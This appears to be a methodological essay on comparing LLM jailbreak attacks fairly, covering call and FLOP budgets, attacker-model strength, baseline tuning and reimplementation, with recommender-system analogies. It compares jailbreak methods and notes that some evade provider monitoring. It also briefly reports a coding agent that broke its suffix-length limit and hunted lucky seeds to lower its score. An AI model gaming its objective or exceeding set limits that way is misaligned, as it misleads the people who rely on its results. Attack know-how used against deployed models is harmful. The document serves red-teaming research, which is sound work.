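Stopping at the first success also makes each result depend on a single verdict from the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several accepted responses per request. For *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), two people labelled 400 responses that the judge had accepted. False positives often affected repeated sampling less than single responses, because most successful runs contained several harmful responses. Runs that stop at the first success lose this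 protection.

He and colleagues propose their own attack, ReCode, so they have an interest in how the older methods perform. ReCode combines one rewrite by the attacker model with random changes and a fixed template, and it averaged 81.0% in the second experiment. They chose its parts after seeing the results of the first experiment, which included the same 100 JailbreakBench requests and two of the same targets. The three new targets are therefore the better test. On those, ReCode averaged 70.3%, compared with 35.3% for ReNeLLM and 35.0% for TAP.

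That is a large lead, but one of the ablations had fewer calls than ReCode. The version without the rewrite tried five templates once each, so it had at most five calls, while ReCode had 20. The ablation's average of 27.2% reflects both the missing rewrite and the smaller number of calls.

The study also leaves out attacks that work through conversation. The counting rule would also apply to them, since every reply from the target is a call, and *MT-JailBench* has shown that equal limits can change how such attacks rank.

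### A second ledger for attacker calls

A method can save target calls by doing more work beforehand. ReNeLLM, for example, checks each rewritten prompt and may send it back to the attacker model several times before the target sees it. He and colleagues therefore keep a second ledger for attacker calls. For a given success rate, they find the smallest target budget at which each method reaches it, and the average number of attacker calls per request at that budget. These are the results for a 60% success rate on Llama 3.1 8B, with JailbreakBench requests:

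| Method | Target calls allowed | Average attacker calls |
|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 |
| TAP | 8 | 16.6 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.5 |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 14 | 17.2 |
| GPTFuzzer | 53 | 29.6 |

The first column gives a limit and the second gives an average. PAIR stops as soon as it succeeds, so its average number of attacker calls can be lower than its limit on target calls.

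One method dominates another if it needs no more calls of either kind and fewer of at least one. PAIR dominates AutoDAN-Turbo because it needs fewer of both (13 against 14, and 7.1 against 17.2). An attacker who cares only about these two counts has no reason to choose AutoDAN-Turbo at this success rate. Neither PAIR nor ReNeLLM dominates the other, so the choice depends on which kind of call is scarcer. Someone with a local attacker model and a closely monitored account would prefer ReNeLLM.

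Whether one method dominates another can depend on the success rate. No method in the table dominates TAP at 60%. At 90%, both ReNeLLM (4 target calls and 30.3 attacker calls) and Rainbow Teaming (82 and 20.0) dominate TAP (89 and 58.5). The other methods don't reach 90% within 100 calls.

This comparison covers only methods that use an attacker model, but methods without one are the hardest to dominate because they make no attacker calls. A single CodeAttack template succeeded on 62% of the HarmBench requests, with one call per request to the same target. If it does as well on the JailbreakBench requests, it dominates all six methods in the table.

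## Count the total computation and the strength of the attacker model

Counting calls gives a short message to a small model the same weight as a long message to a large one. It also leaves out gradient steps, in which the attacker uses a model's internals without asking for a response. A compute-matched comparison measures all of this work in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, and gives every method the same total.

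Computer security researchers rate a system partly by how much computation an attacker needs to break it. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to three attacks: PAIR, GCG and JailBroken, which picks at random from eight fixed templates.

### The cost of one step

A forward pass, in which a model processes text, takes about 2 × parameters × tokens FLOPs, because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. A backward pass, which computes gradients, takes about twice as many. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, a researcher should count only the parameters in use.

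Ehghaghi and colleagues give a formula for one step of each attack:

- Templates: 2 × target parameters × response tokens + 2 × judge parameters × judge tokens
- PAIR: the same, plus 2 × attacker parameters × attacker tokens
- GCG: the same as templates, plus (128 + 3) × 2 × target parameters × tokens in the request and suffix

The 128 is the number of candidate suffixes that GCG tries in each step, each of which takes one forward pass. The 3 covers the backward pass and a 50% allowance for the extra work of choosing tokens.

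The table applies these formulas to a target with 7 billion parameters (7B) and an 8B judge. It uses lengths from the middle of the paper's ranges: 250 tokens for the response, 2,000 for the judge, and 100 for the request and suffix. The paper gives no typical length for PAIR's attacker model, so the table assumes 1,000 tokens and a 7B model. One TFLOP is a trillion FLOPs.

| TFLOPs per step | Templates | PAIR | GCG |
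|---|---|---|---|
| Target's response | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Judge | 32.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| Attacker model | – | 14.0 | – |
| Candidates and gradient | – | – | 183.4 |
| Total | 35.5 | 49.5 | 218.9 |

The judge accounts for 90% of the computation in a template step. A GCG step uses about 6 times as much computation as a template step if the judge is included, and 53 times as much if it is not. A researcher can therefore change the result greatly by choosing a larger or smaller judge.

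The total should include the judge's computation if the attack uses its verdicts. In this study, PAIR's attacker model receives each verdict, and all three attacks stop at the first success. A judge that only scores the stored responses afterwards is part of the evaluation, and its computation should go in a separate column.

The formulas also leave out the computation the target uses to process the prompt. For a 500-token template, that would add 7 TFLOPs, twice the amount used to generate the response.

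### A reported total smaller than one step

These estimates don't fit the paper's results. Against Qwen2.5-7B, the template attack reportedly needed an average of 22.8 TFLOPs per request to reach a 50% success rate. Every request gets at least one step, so the average can't be lower than the compute for one step, which should be about 35.5 TFLOPs. The mismatch is worse for Tulu3-Base, an 8B model without safety training, where the reported average is 9.2 TFLOPs but one step should take 36.

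The most likely explanation is that the stated lengths are in characters. An English token is about four characters long, so dividing the lengths by four converts them to tokens. The computation is then 9.0 TFLOPs for a template step against an 8B target and 61.4 TFLOPs for a GCG step. The reported figures for Tulu3-Base are 9.2 and 59.3, which are consistent with these estimates if at least half of the requests succeeded on the first step.

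The judge's settings also support this. Its input includes at most 1,000 characters of the request and 1,500 of the response, together about 625 tokens. Its instructions add perhaps 300 more, so the input couldn't have reached 2,000 tokens. But Ehghaghi and colleagues describe the lengths as exact token counts, so this remains an inference.

If it is right, the mistake affects the stated lengths but not the reported totals. The ratio between the attacks also stays the same, because all the lengths shrink by the same factor. In the paper's own figures for Tulu3-Base, GCG uses 6.4 times as much computation as templates, close to the estimate above. Reviewers can check any FLOP count this way in a few minutes if the paper states the model sizes and lengths.

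### What changed when researchers counted FLOPs

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten open models with up to 8B parameters, using 200 HarmBench requests and 100 from JailbreakBench. Each attack had up to ten steps per request, and they repeated every run with ten random seeds. For each step limit, they plotted the success rate against the average FLOPs used per request. They also reported the FLOPs needed to reach a 50% success rate.

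The most useful result for choosing baselines comes from Tulu3-8B-DPO, a version of Tulu3 that its developers had trained on preference data, which consists of comparisons between responses:

| Attack on Tulu3-8B-DPO, HarmBench | Success within ten steps | TFLOPs per request to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 67% | 40.9 |
| PAIR | 75% | 79.9 |
| GCG | 52% | 521.2 |

PAIR has the higher success rate when each method gets ten steps, but templates reach 50% success with about half the computation. On JailbreakBench, PAIR leads by only one point (74% against 73%) and needs 2.4 times as much computation to reach 50%. Templates also reached 50% with less computation than PAIR on all eight of the other models on which the team ran both attacks.

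A paper that reports only success within ten steps would therefore leave out an important advantage of the template baseline. But these results don't show that templates are better at every compute budget, because the study stopped both attacks after ten steps. A full comparison would let the template attack continue until it had used as much computation as PAIR, and PAIR might still be ahead at that point.

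The results are even weaker evidence about GCG, because the 52% measures it at the very beginning of its search. GCG usually tests 256,000 candidates, 200 times as many as here. It changes one token per step, so ten steps can replace at most half of its 20-token suffix.

PAIR may also have been weaker than usual. Its attacker model was Qwen2.5-7B, which saw only the previous prompt, the response and a yes-or-no verdict. A stronger attacker or more detailed feedback might have changed its ranking.

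Comparing FLOPs between targets takes more care. GCG needed 20 times as much computation to reach 50% on Qwen2.5-7B as on the 0.5B version. By the formula, each step against the larger model takes about five times as much computation, so GCG needed only about four times as many steps. The computation needed also depends on the requests. On one model, the FLOPs needed to reach 50% with templates varied about fivefold between categories of harm.

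### Disagreement about the cheapest attack

*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) also compared attacks by FLOPs. In its tests of gradient-style optimisation, refinement by prompting, repeated sampling and genetic search, the prompting methods tended to use computation more efficiently than the optimisation methods.

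Boreiko and colleagues also counted all the computation used to generate an attack, but reached a different conclusion. In their tests, methods that search over individual tokens clearly outperformed attacks written by a language model. PRS, which had the highest success rate, also did best on FLOPs.

The studies used different targets, judges and versions of the attacks, so they don't directly contradict each other. The budget may explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues describe each attack's progress with a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. A simple version is

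success rate = m × (1 − e^(−C/c)),

where C is the computation spent, m is the highest rate that the method approaches, and c determines how quickly it gets there. Suppose a prompting method has m = 60% and c = 10 TFLOPs, while an optimisation method has m = 90% and c = 50. With 10 TFLOPs, the prompting method leads by 38% to 16%. With 100 TFLOPs, the optimisation method leads by 78% to 60%. "More efficient" and "more successful" can thus describe different methods in the same experiment.

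PRS also benefits from a template that people wrote beforehand, and the FLOP count leaves out that work. Because PRS is partly a template attack, its success doesn't show that token search alone takes little compute.

The full curve is more informative than a single threshold. On another version of Tulu3, neither PAIR nor GCG reached a 50% success rate within ten steps, so the 50% measure gives infinity for both. But PAIR succeeded on 42% of the requests and GCG on 31%, and PAIR used much less computation.

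### Same size, different attacker

Two attacker models can use the same FLOPs per token but differ in how well they attack. He and colleagues also swapped their two attacker models, both of about 7B parameters, on JailbreakBench. The table gives average success rates over five targets, with 100 target calls per request.

| Method | Attacker: Qwen2.5-7B | Attacker: Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 77.2% | 66.4% |
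| TAP | 71.6% | 68.8% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 60.6% | 67.0% |
| PAIR | 54.4% | 62.6% |

Rainbow Teaming leads PAIR by 23 points with one attacker model and by 4 with the other, and it falls from first to third among these four methods. The change of 3 points for TAP could easily be noise, but the larger changes are a good reason to test more than one attacker model.

The attacker model's capability can matter even more than the amount of computation. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) examined more than 500 attacker-target pairs. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The paper attributes Crescendo's original success to its use of GPT-4 as the attacker model. A later study that runs Crescendo with a small attacker model uses a much weaker baseline than the original.

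This makes the attacker model a confounder, meaning that it can produce a difference between two methods that readers then credit to the methods themselves. Suppose a team reports 60% for its new method with a 70B attacker and 40% for PAIR with a 7B attacker. Running the two missing combinations might give these invented results:

| Method | 7B attacker | 70B attacker |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 40% | 57% |
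| New method | 45% | 60% |

With the same 70B attacker, the lead is 3 points instead of 20. A team that can't run all four combinations should at least run PAIR with the new method's attacker model. It should also check how often the attacker model refuses to write a prompt, since refusals alone can make a very capable model a poor attacker.

Methods that use the same attacker model can still differ in total computation, and matching the totals may require different attacker models. Under the assumptions in the first table, replacing PAIR's 7B attacker with a 70B one raises the computation per step from 49.5 to 175.5 TFLOPs. For the same total, PAIR could make about 3.5 times as many attempts with the small attacker. A comparison with the same attacker model tests the search procedure. If the claim is about the best use of a fixed amount of hardware, the comparison should allow a different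 attacker model for each method within the total budget.

### One-off costs and the break-even point

Some methods do much of their computation before the first test request, such as training an attacker model or building a library of strategies, and may then need little for each request. Leaving out this preparation can greatly understate the computation such a method uses. But if the preparation produces a reusable tool, counting all of it against a small test can greatly overstate the computation the tool needs per request.

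Suppose the librarian wants to test chatbots on a large catalogue of novels. Method A is a refinement attack that needs no preparation and uses 250 TFLOPs per novel. Method B uses a 7B attacker that she has to train first, after which it uses 40 TFLOPs per novel. The two methods extract the culprit equally often.

Training takes a forward and a backward pass, or about 6 × parameters × tokens. With 50 million tokens of training text, the cost is

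6 × 7 billion × 50 million = 2.1 million TFLOPs.

Each novel then saves 210 TFLOPs, so the break-even point is

2,100,000 / (250 − 40) = 10,000 novels.

| Novels tested | Method A, TFLOPs per novel | Method B, including training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 250 | 21,040 |
| 10,000 | 250 | 250 |
| 100,000 | 250 | 61 |

On a benchmark with 100 requests, method B uses 84 times as much computation as the other method. A developer who runs 100,000 tests would save about three quarters of the computation by using method B. The paper should therefore report the one-off computation, the computation per request and the number of requests at which the two methods' totals are equal. This calculation makes sense only if both methods reach the same success rate, and a real calculation would also include the target responses and verdicts that the training used.

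The result also depends on how long the trained attacker remains useful. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* warns that trained attackers often transfer poorly to newer targets. If the librarian had to retrain her attacker for every new chatbot and tested each one on 2,000 novels, method B would never save enough computation to make up for the training.

The same arithmetic applies to calls. In the AutoRedTeamer comparison, AutoDAN-Turbo needed 60,000 calls to prepare, which adds 250 calls to each of the 240 requests in that test. If the preparation were spread over 24,000 requests, it would add 2.5 calls to each.

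Human design time is harder to include. Producing a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks counts as zero FLOPs, even if someone spent months writing them. He et al. acknowledge that their count of target calls also leaves out the work of developing templates by hand.

Whether to count the time people spent designing an attack depends on the threat model. An attacker who can download a published template spends no time designing it, so a fair baseline counts only the computation needed to run the template. But a team that claims its method saves human work should report the hours people spent designing the method, including the versions that failed.

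Implementing an old attack now takes much less effort than inventing one. *Jailbreak Foundry* reports that its coding agents needed an average of 28.2 minutes to implement each attack. Researchers who use these implementations still have to equalise the budgets themselves, because the system's standard tests run each attack with its default settings.

### Choosing the unit

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue for counting FLOPs because this puts gradient steps, attacker calls and target calls on one scale. Unlike running time, FLOPs also don't depend on the GPU or how efficiently a program uses it.

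However, researchers can only estimate the FLOPs of a closed model. He and colleagues also object that attacks using equal FLOPs can differ greatly in how much the target's provider sees. In the first table, for example, one GCG step uses about as much computation as six template steps. If GCG runs on a substitute model, the provider sees nothing until the attacker sends the finished prompt, while the six template steps make six calls that the provider could flag.

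The objection is strong for attacks on commercial services and much weaker for open models, whose size is public and which an attacker can run without anyone watching. The claim should determine the main unit:

| Unit | When to use it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Target calls | The provider limits or monitors access | Work on the attacker's own computers, and the length of each call |
| Tokens | The target's size is secret, or the methods use very different lengths of text | Differences in model size |
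| FLOPs | The models are open, or a method uses gradients or training | Detection and human work |
| Money | A developer is choosing a tool, or an attacker pays for commercial models | Later changes in price |
| Time | There is a deadline, or the comparison includes people | Differences in hardware and in how much runs in parallel |

Counting tokens as well as calls is useful, even when calls are the main unit. He et al. allowed reasoning models up to 3,072 generated tokens per call and other models up to 1,024, so a call to one target could be three times as long as a call to another.

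Running time can give a rough check on FLOPs. In the study by Ehghaghi and colleagues, one run with 200 requests on a single GPU took half an hour to an hour with templates or PAIR, and 3 to 10 hours with GCG. This is broadly consistent with the sixfold difference in computation per step.

For a closed target, a paper can report target calls and tokens, and give FLOPs only for the models the attacker runs. To keep these options open, it is simplest to log every model call during the experiment, with the model's name, its role, the input and output tokens, and the time taken. Gradient steps and training need their own entries.

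## Tune and implement the baselines as carefully as the new method

Two methods can have equal budgets on the test requests and still differ in how carefully they were tuned. Researchers have usually spent months tuning their new attack, but they may run an older one only once, with its code's default settings. Part of the new method's lead may then come from the extra tuning.

The best-documented cases come from research on recommender systems. A recommender predicts which items a person will like, based on what many people have rated, bought or clicked on. The library could use one to suggest novels. A common method, matrix factorisation, gives every reader and every novel a short list of numbers, which it learns from past loans. To predict how well a novel suits a reader, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. A reader with (2, 1) and a novel with (3, −1) score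 6 − 1 = 5. To test a recommender, researchers hide some known choices or ratings and measure how well it predicts them.

### Old recommenders, set up properly

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 papers that introduced neural-network recommenders at leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They could reproduce the results of only seven with reasonable effort. They reran these seven on the original data, using the settings originally reported as best, and added simple baselines, such as recommending items similar to those the user had chosen. They used a search program to try 35 combinations of settings for each baseline.

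Six of the seven neural methods often lost to the simple ones. On one dataset, the best method was to show every user the same list of the most popular items. The top five items on that list included the hidden item 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural method. The seventh neural method beat the simple baselines by 10% to 20%, but on one dataset it scored about the same as a tuned linear method from 2011 on the measure that the team had tuned for. A longer study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

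The original comparisons had several flaws. One paper copied the settings of two baselines from earlier papers instead of tuning them for its own data. Another tuned only one of a baseline's settings. Both papers' code used the test results to choose the new method's number of training rounds. A third method had a 50% lead on a published test set that didn't look like a random sample, but with properly random data, it did about as well as the list of popular items.

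Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, studied MovieLens 10M, a benchmark on which papers had reported steady progress from new methods for five years. The benchmark measures root-mean-square error (RMSE), roughly the typical error in a predicted film rating, so lower is better. Earlier papers had reported an RMSE of 0.8197 for a Bayesian version of matrix factorisation, which made it one of the weakest baselines. When Rendle and his co-authors ran it themselves, they got 0.7633, slightly better than the best published result for a new method, 0.7634. They reduced the RMSE to 0.7485 by adding information about dates and viewing histories, a technique about ten years old.

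For another version of matrix factorisation, they tried only eight combinations of settings, chosen from ranges that had worked in an earlier competition, and still beat the published baseline results by a wide margin. They argue that a search can't replace experience with a method. A newcomer may search the wrong range, or may not know that the method needs its data shuffled or its training stopped early.

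That earlier competition was the Netflix Prize, which rewarded the first team to reduce the error of Netflix's recommender by 10%. Because only the score counted, competitors kept improving old methods as well as inventing new ones. The reported RMSE of plain matrix factorisation fell from 0.9094 to 0.8985 on the same test, slightly more than the competition's best score improved between the 2007 and 2008 progress prizes. Academic researchers have less incentive to do such work, because a better result for an old method seldom counts as a contribution.

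### When the baseline has a hidden fault

In a third case, *Neural Collaborative Filtering* (2017) proposed replacing the multiply-and-add step of matrix factorisation with a neural network, and reported better results. Many later papers used this neural method as a baseline.

Rendle, Krichene and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited*, tested plain matrix factorisation on the same data with the same evaluation code. In this test, a recommender ranks 101 items, one of which the user chose, and scores a hit if that item is in the top ten. Matrix factorisation scored 72.9% on film data and 89.0% on Pinterest data, compared with 70.9% and 87.8% for the combined neural method. These margins are small, but they reverse the original conclusion.

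Rendle and his co-authors used other researchers' results for the neural method, which avoided the suspicion that they had run a rival's method badly. They acknowledge that more tuning might improve the neural method too. Even Ferrari Dacrema's team, which set out to tune its baselines carefully, had got only 71.1% and 87.6% from its own version of matrix factorisation.

The original paper had also included a form of matrix factorisation, with much worse results. Poor tuning may be one reason. Another is that this version multiplied each product by an extra weight, which can disable the penalty on large numbers that normally stops a model from memorising its data. The penalty didn't cover the weight. Suppose a reader's number is 2, the novel's is 3 and the weight is 1. The product is 6, and the penalty is proportional to 2² + 3² = 13. If the first two numbers shrink to 0.2 and 0.3 while the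 weight grows to 100, the product is still 6, but the penalty is proportional to only 0.13. A researcher could therefore tune the size of the penalty without achieving anything.

Xu, Ruan and colleagues, who hadn't written the original paper, responded with a theoretical analysis in *Rethinking Neural vs. Matrix-Factorization Collaborative Filtering* (2021). They concluded that the two kinds of model can represent similar patterns, and each has advantages and disadvantages that depend on the learning setting. Their analysis is a reason not to dismiss the neural approach, but it doesn't correct the original experiment.

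Poorly tuned baselines can make almost any method look good. In *Everyone’s a Winner! On Hyperparameter Tuning of Recommendation Models*, Shehzad and Jannach (2023) showed that each of seven recent neural recommenders could appear to beat the state of the art if the competing models were left untuned. Berling and Svahn (2025) report that Shehzad and Jannach also found that only a minority of papers documented their tuning. In *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) investigated five recent models that try to infer what a customer wants, because a growing number of studies had traced reported improvements to weak or untuned baselines.

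### What carries over to red teaming

All three faults can affect attacks. Tuning matters at least as much, since GCG was sensitive to suffix length in the JailTrickBench tests. Reimplementing an attack can introduce faults as easily as reimplementing a recommender, and they are hard to notice because a broken attack looks like a weak one.

Copying a published number is usually riskier for attacks. Rendle and his co-authors could do it because the data and evaluation code were public and unchanged, and any error probably favoured the rival method. When a published success rate was measured against a commercial model, the model or the test setup may be private or may have changed, and an error may not favour the rival method.

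The main difference is that targets change. The MovieLens ratings were the same in 2019 as in 2013, but a provider can update a model or block an attack at any time, so settings that worked last year may no longer be the best. In 2019, Rendle and colleagues proposed discouraging authors from running many baselines themselves and relying instead on standard benchmarks where a whole community has tuned the old methods. This could work for open models, which anyone can keep in their original form, but for commercial targets researchers have to tune the baselines again.

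Tuning an attack also raises problems that tuning a recommender doesn't. Every trial against a commercial target uses API calls, and the provider may flag some of them. An attack's success rate also depends on a judge, rather than on true answers in a test set as a recommender's score does, so a long search may end up with settings that exploit the judge's mistakes.

### A hundred trials for each attack

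*Claudini* (2026) gives the most thorough example of tuning attack baselines. It describes coding agents that design new attack algorithms, mostly by combining and adjusting old ones, and compares these algorithms with 33 published methods. The attacks have full access to the target's weights and search for a short suffix that makes the target produce a specified output.

In the main experiment, the specified output was a string of ten random tokens, which prevents a method from relying on tricks that suit one kind of request. Methods were compared by loss, which falls towards zero as the target model becomes more likely to produce the string. Every method had the same suffix length and the same budget of 10¹⁷ FLOPs.

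The researchers first ran the published methods with standard settings and selected 25 of the best. They then gave each of these 100 trials with Optuna, a program that uses the results so far to choose the next settings. Finally, they tested the 12 most promising tuned versions on new strings and five open models. The table shows the average loss for some of them:

| Attack | Standard settings | After 100 trials |
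|---|---|---|
| I-GCG | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| MAC | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| TAO | 3.26 | 3.46 |
| ADC | 4.47 | 6.03 |

The agent's best algorithms averaged 1.85 and beat even the tuned baselines. But tuning reduced their lead from 1.38 over the best result with standard settings (3.23) to 0.66 over the best tuned baseline.

With standard settings, seven of the other methods, most of them modifications of GCG, had a lower loss than GCG. After tuning, GCG did as well as or better than six of those seven had with standard settings. A paper that introduced one of the six and compared it with untuned GCG could therefore have reported an improvement that tuning GCG would also have achieved, at least on this task.

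### Why the final test needs new requests

Tuning helped nine of the 12 attacks and hurt three. The worst case was ADC, and the results for each model show what happened:

| Average loss of ADC | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 |
| After tuning | 5.24 | 10.89 | 7.02 | 1.27 | 5.74 |

Optuna tuned every attack on Qwen2.5-7B alone, and the new settings suited that model but were worse on the other four. This is overfitting, in which a search finds settings that suit the particular examples it used. It can happen with requests as well as with models. On the same model, I-GCG's best trial had a loss of 1.41 on the strings used for tuning but 2.24 on new strings.

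Chance alone can produce a similar effect. Suppose a researcher tries 40 settings of a new method on 50 requests, and every setting has a true success rate of 50%. Each measured rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If the results are independent, the best of the 40 will be about 2.2 standard errors above the true rate on average, or around 65%. An equally good baseline that is run only once will score around 50%, so unequal tuning alone gives the new method a 15-point lead. On new requests, both methods would score about 50%.

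In practice the settings are tested on the same requests, so their results tend to rise and fall together and the effect is smaller. Testing on new requests doesn't remove the whole advantage of unequal tuning, because some of the settings found in a long search really are better. That part of the advantage disappears only if the baseline is tuned with a comparable search.

Random seeds can cause the same problem. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu found in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) that the best settings for a learning program can depend strongly on the random seed used to tune it. An attack that makes random choices should therefore be tested on seeds that weren't used to tune it.

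In another *Claudini* experiment, the ranking of two attacks reversed on new requests. The target was a model that screens messages for harmful content, and the agent developed its attacks on a single request. On that request, the published attack TAO had a loss of 0.01, while the agent's best attack had 0.13. On 40 new requests, TAO had a loss of 1.23 and succeeded 30% of the time, while the agent's attack had a loss of 0.23 and succeeded 80% of the time.

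The agent could overfit too. Late in one run, it stopped improving the algorithm and instead lengthened the suffix beyond the limit, searched for lucky random seeds and started each attempt from the previous solution. The loss on the development request fell to 0.028, but the changes didn't help on new requests. People developing a method can do something similar by accident when they keep changes that happen to raise the score.

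### Was the tuning effort equal?

*Claudini* gives the agent and Optuna the same computation for each run of an attack. The preparation differed in several ways:

| | The agent | Optuna |
|---|---|---|
| Number of experiments | 100 | 100 for each of 25 attacks |
| Models used | Three, one after another | One |
| What it could change | The algorithm and its settings | The settings of one attack |
| What it started from | The code and results of the published methods | One published method |
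| Limit on its own reasoning | None | Not applicable |

The baselines got more experiments, 2,500 in total. However, the agent could learn from three models and moved to the next when progress slowed, which should make its algorithms less dependent on any one model. The results are consistent with this. The agent's algorithm v82, one of the two that averaged 1.85, has its largest lead on Qwen2.5-7B. Without that model, v82's average loss is 2.25, compared with 2.33 for the tuned version of MAC.

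On Llama 2 7B, v82 had a loss of 4.49, worse than both tuned GCG (3.05) and untuned GCG (4.15), even though the agent had used this model during development. On the two models that neither the agent nor Optuna had used, v82 averaged 1.1 and tuned MAC 1.6. So the agent's advantage extends to new models, but it is much smaller than the tenfold difference *Claudini* reports for the strings and model used in development.

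It is also hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from a better algorithm, because v82 was the best of 46 variants the agent tried that shared the same algorithm and differed only in their settings. Another useful baseline would be a published attack that an agent has tuned on the same three models without changing the attack's steps. Similarly, *Claudini* recommends that inventors of new attacks either compare them with baselines that an agent has tuned or tune their own attacks in the same way.

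One of its own headline results doesn't appear to meet this standard. In the experiment with the screening model, the best published attack succeeded on 48% of the requests and the agent's best attack on 80%, but the description mentions no tuning of the published attacks. The comparison on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injections, is stronger evidence. The agent's best attack succeeded on all 50 test cases there, and the best tuned baseline on 82%.

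### A mean gap of 0.26 points

Tuning a baseline can't fix errors in its implementation. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, the largest check of reimplemented attacks, coding agents rebuilt 30 published attacks and ran each one with a target, dataset and judge as close as possible to those in the original paper.

On average, the rebuilt attacks had success rates 0.26 percentage points above the published ones. This sounds almost perfect, but positive and negative gaps cancel out in such an average. If one rebuilt attack is 15 points too strong and another is 15 points too weak, the mean gap is zero and both baselines are wrong. The mean absolute gap, which ignores the sign, was 5.7 points, and individual gaps ranged from −16 to +20:

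| Attack | Published ASR | Rebuilt ASR | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 88.0% | +20.0 |
| ReNeLLM | 58.9% | 72.4% | +13.5 |
| PAIR | 62.0% | 64.0% | +2.0 |
| TAP | 94.0% | 86.0% | −8.0 |
| SCP | 91.8% | 80.0% | −11.8 |
| ISA | 72.0% | 56.0% | −16.0 |

A researcher compares a new method with particular baselines, so the gap between the rebuilt and published results matters for those baselines. If a new method succeeded on 65% of the requests under the conditions of the ISA test, it would beat the rebuilt ISA by 9 points but fall 7 points short of the published result.

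The small mean combines two groups of attacks with opposite results. For the 22 attacks where the agents could consult the original code, the rebuilt versions averaged 2.0 points above the published results. For the other eight, where the agents had only the paper, the rebuilt versions averaged 4.5 points below. With so few attacks, chance could explain part of this difference.

The team also tested this directly by rebuilding five attacks with and without the original code. The average success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without it, and for one complicated attack the difference was 48.6 percentage points. The team chose some of the five because their rebuilt versions had exceeded the published results by the most, so the typical benefit of having the code is probably smaller. Even so, a baseline rebuilt from a paper's text needs a particularly careful check.

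The result also depends on which AI model does the rebuilding. When the team used a different model to plan the implementation of that same complicated attack, the attack's success rate dropped from 100% to 46%. Rebuilding a baseline with an agent saves time, but the rebuilt version may not be faithful to the original.

*Jailbreak Foundry* also repaired its attacks unevenly. Attacks that fell more than 10 points short of their published results got another round of repairs, while those that exceeded them by any amount didn't. The repairs reduced the average shortfall of six attacks from 16.2 to 7.6 points. Without them, the mean gap over all 30 attacks would have been roughly −1.5 points. Putting more work into weak attacks is sensible for someone who needs strong baselines, but the 10-point threshold left TAP 8 points short.

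A gap in success rate doesn't always mean the code is wrong. A manual check of the rebuilt ReNeLLM found the main steps intact, despite its 13.5-point gap. The rebuilt version used a fixed temperature where the original had varied it, and some commercial models don't give exactly repeatable results. A matching success rate doesn't prove the code is right either, because two errors can cancel out. For one attack, the team therefore also compared the original and rebuilt versions attempt by attempt on three requests. Both versions succeeded on the same two requests and failed on the third.

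Some changes to a baseline are deliberate. *Claudini* removed the parts of older attacks that were specific to harmful requests, such as prompt templates and judges, to compare the search procedures alone. PRS then came 27th of 33, although it had won easily in the tests by Boreiko and colleagues, where it kept its template. *Claudini* states that a low rank on its task doesn't mean an attack is weak. A paper that modifies a baseline like this should give the modified version its own name, so that readers don't apply the result to the original.

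### Giving every method the same chance

A fair procedure tunes each baseline as much as the new method, on the same data, and runs the final test on separate data. Suppose the librarian has 200 novels and tested each of 40 versions of her new attack on the same 50 of them, with ten target calls per novel, for a total of 20,000 calls.

1. **Check the implementation first.** She starts from the inventors' code, if it is available, and tries to reproduce one published result on the original target. Before she begins, she decides how large a gap she will accept for each baseline. If the original target no longer exists, she can compare the prompts and decisions of the two versions step by step.

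2. **List the settings.** The list should include choices that appear only in the code, such as the number of retries or the maximum length of a response. If she isn't familiar with a method, she can ask its inventors which settings matter and what ranges are sensible.

3. **Divide the requests.** She keeps the 50 novels she has already used for tuning, sets aside another 50 for checking the best settings, and reserves the last 100 for the final test. If she wants to claim that her method works on other chatbots, at least one chatbot should play no part in the tuning.

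4. **Match the effort.** Each baseline gets 20,000 target calls for tuning, the same as her own method. Versions of the new method that she abandoned count towards its total. For the search itself, *Where Do We Go From Here?* (2022), a set of guidelines for testing recommenders, recommends Bayesian optimisation, the approach that Optuna takes in *Claudini*, with at least 40 trials. The standard settings should be one of the trials.

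5. **Check the best few settings again.** She takes the three best versions of each method, including her own, and runs them on the second set of 50 novels with new random seeds. This makes it less likely that she will pick a version that was merely lucky.

6. **Run the final test once.** She fixes one version of each method and runs it on the remaining 100 novels. She also runs each baseline with its standard settings, so that readers can see what the tuning changed.

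Fully tuning five baselines would take 100,000 calls. If that is too many, a researcher can run ten trials for each baseline (25,000 calls in total) and then another 30 for each of the best two (30,000 calls in total). This saves 45,000 calls, but it may eliminate a method that needs a longer search, so the paper should state which baselines were dropped and when.

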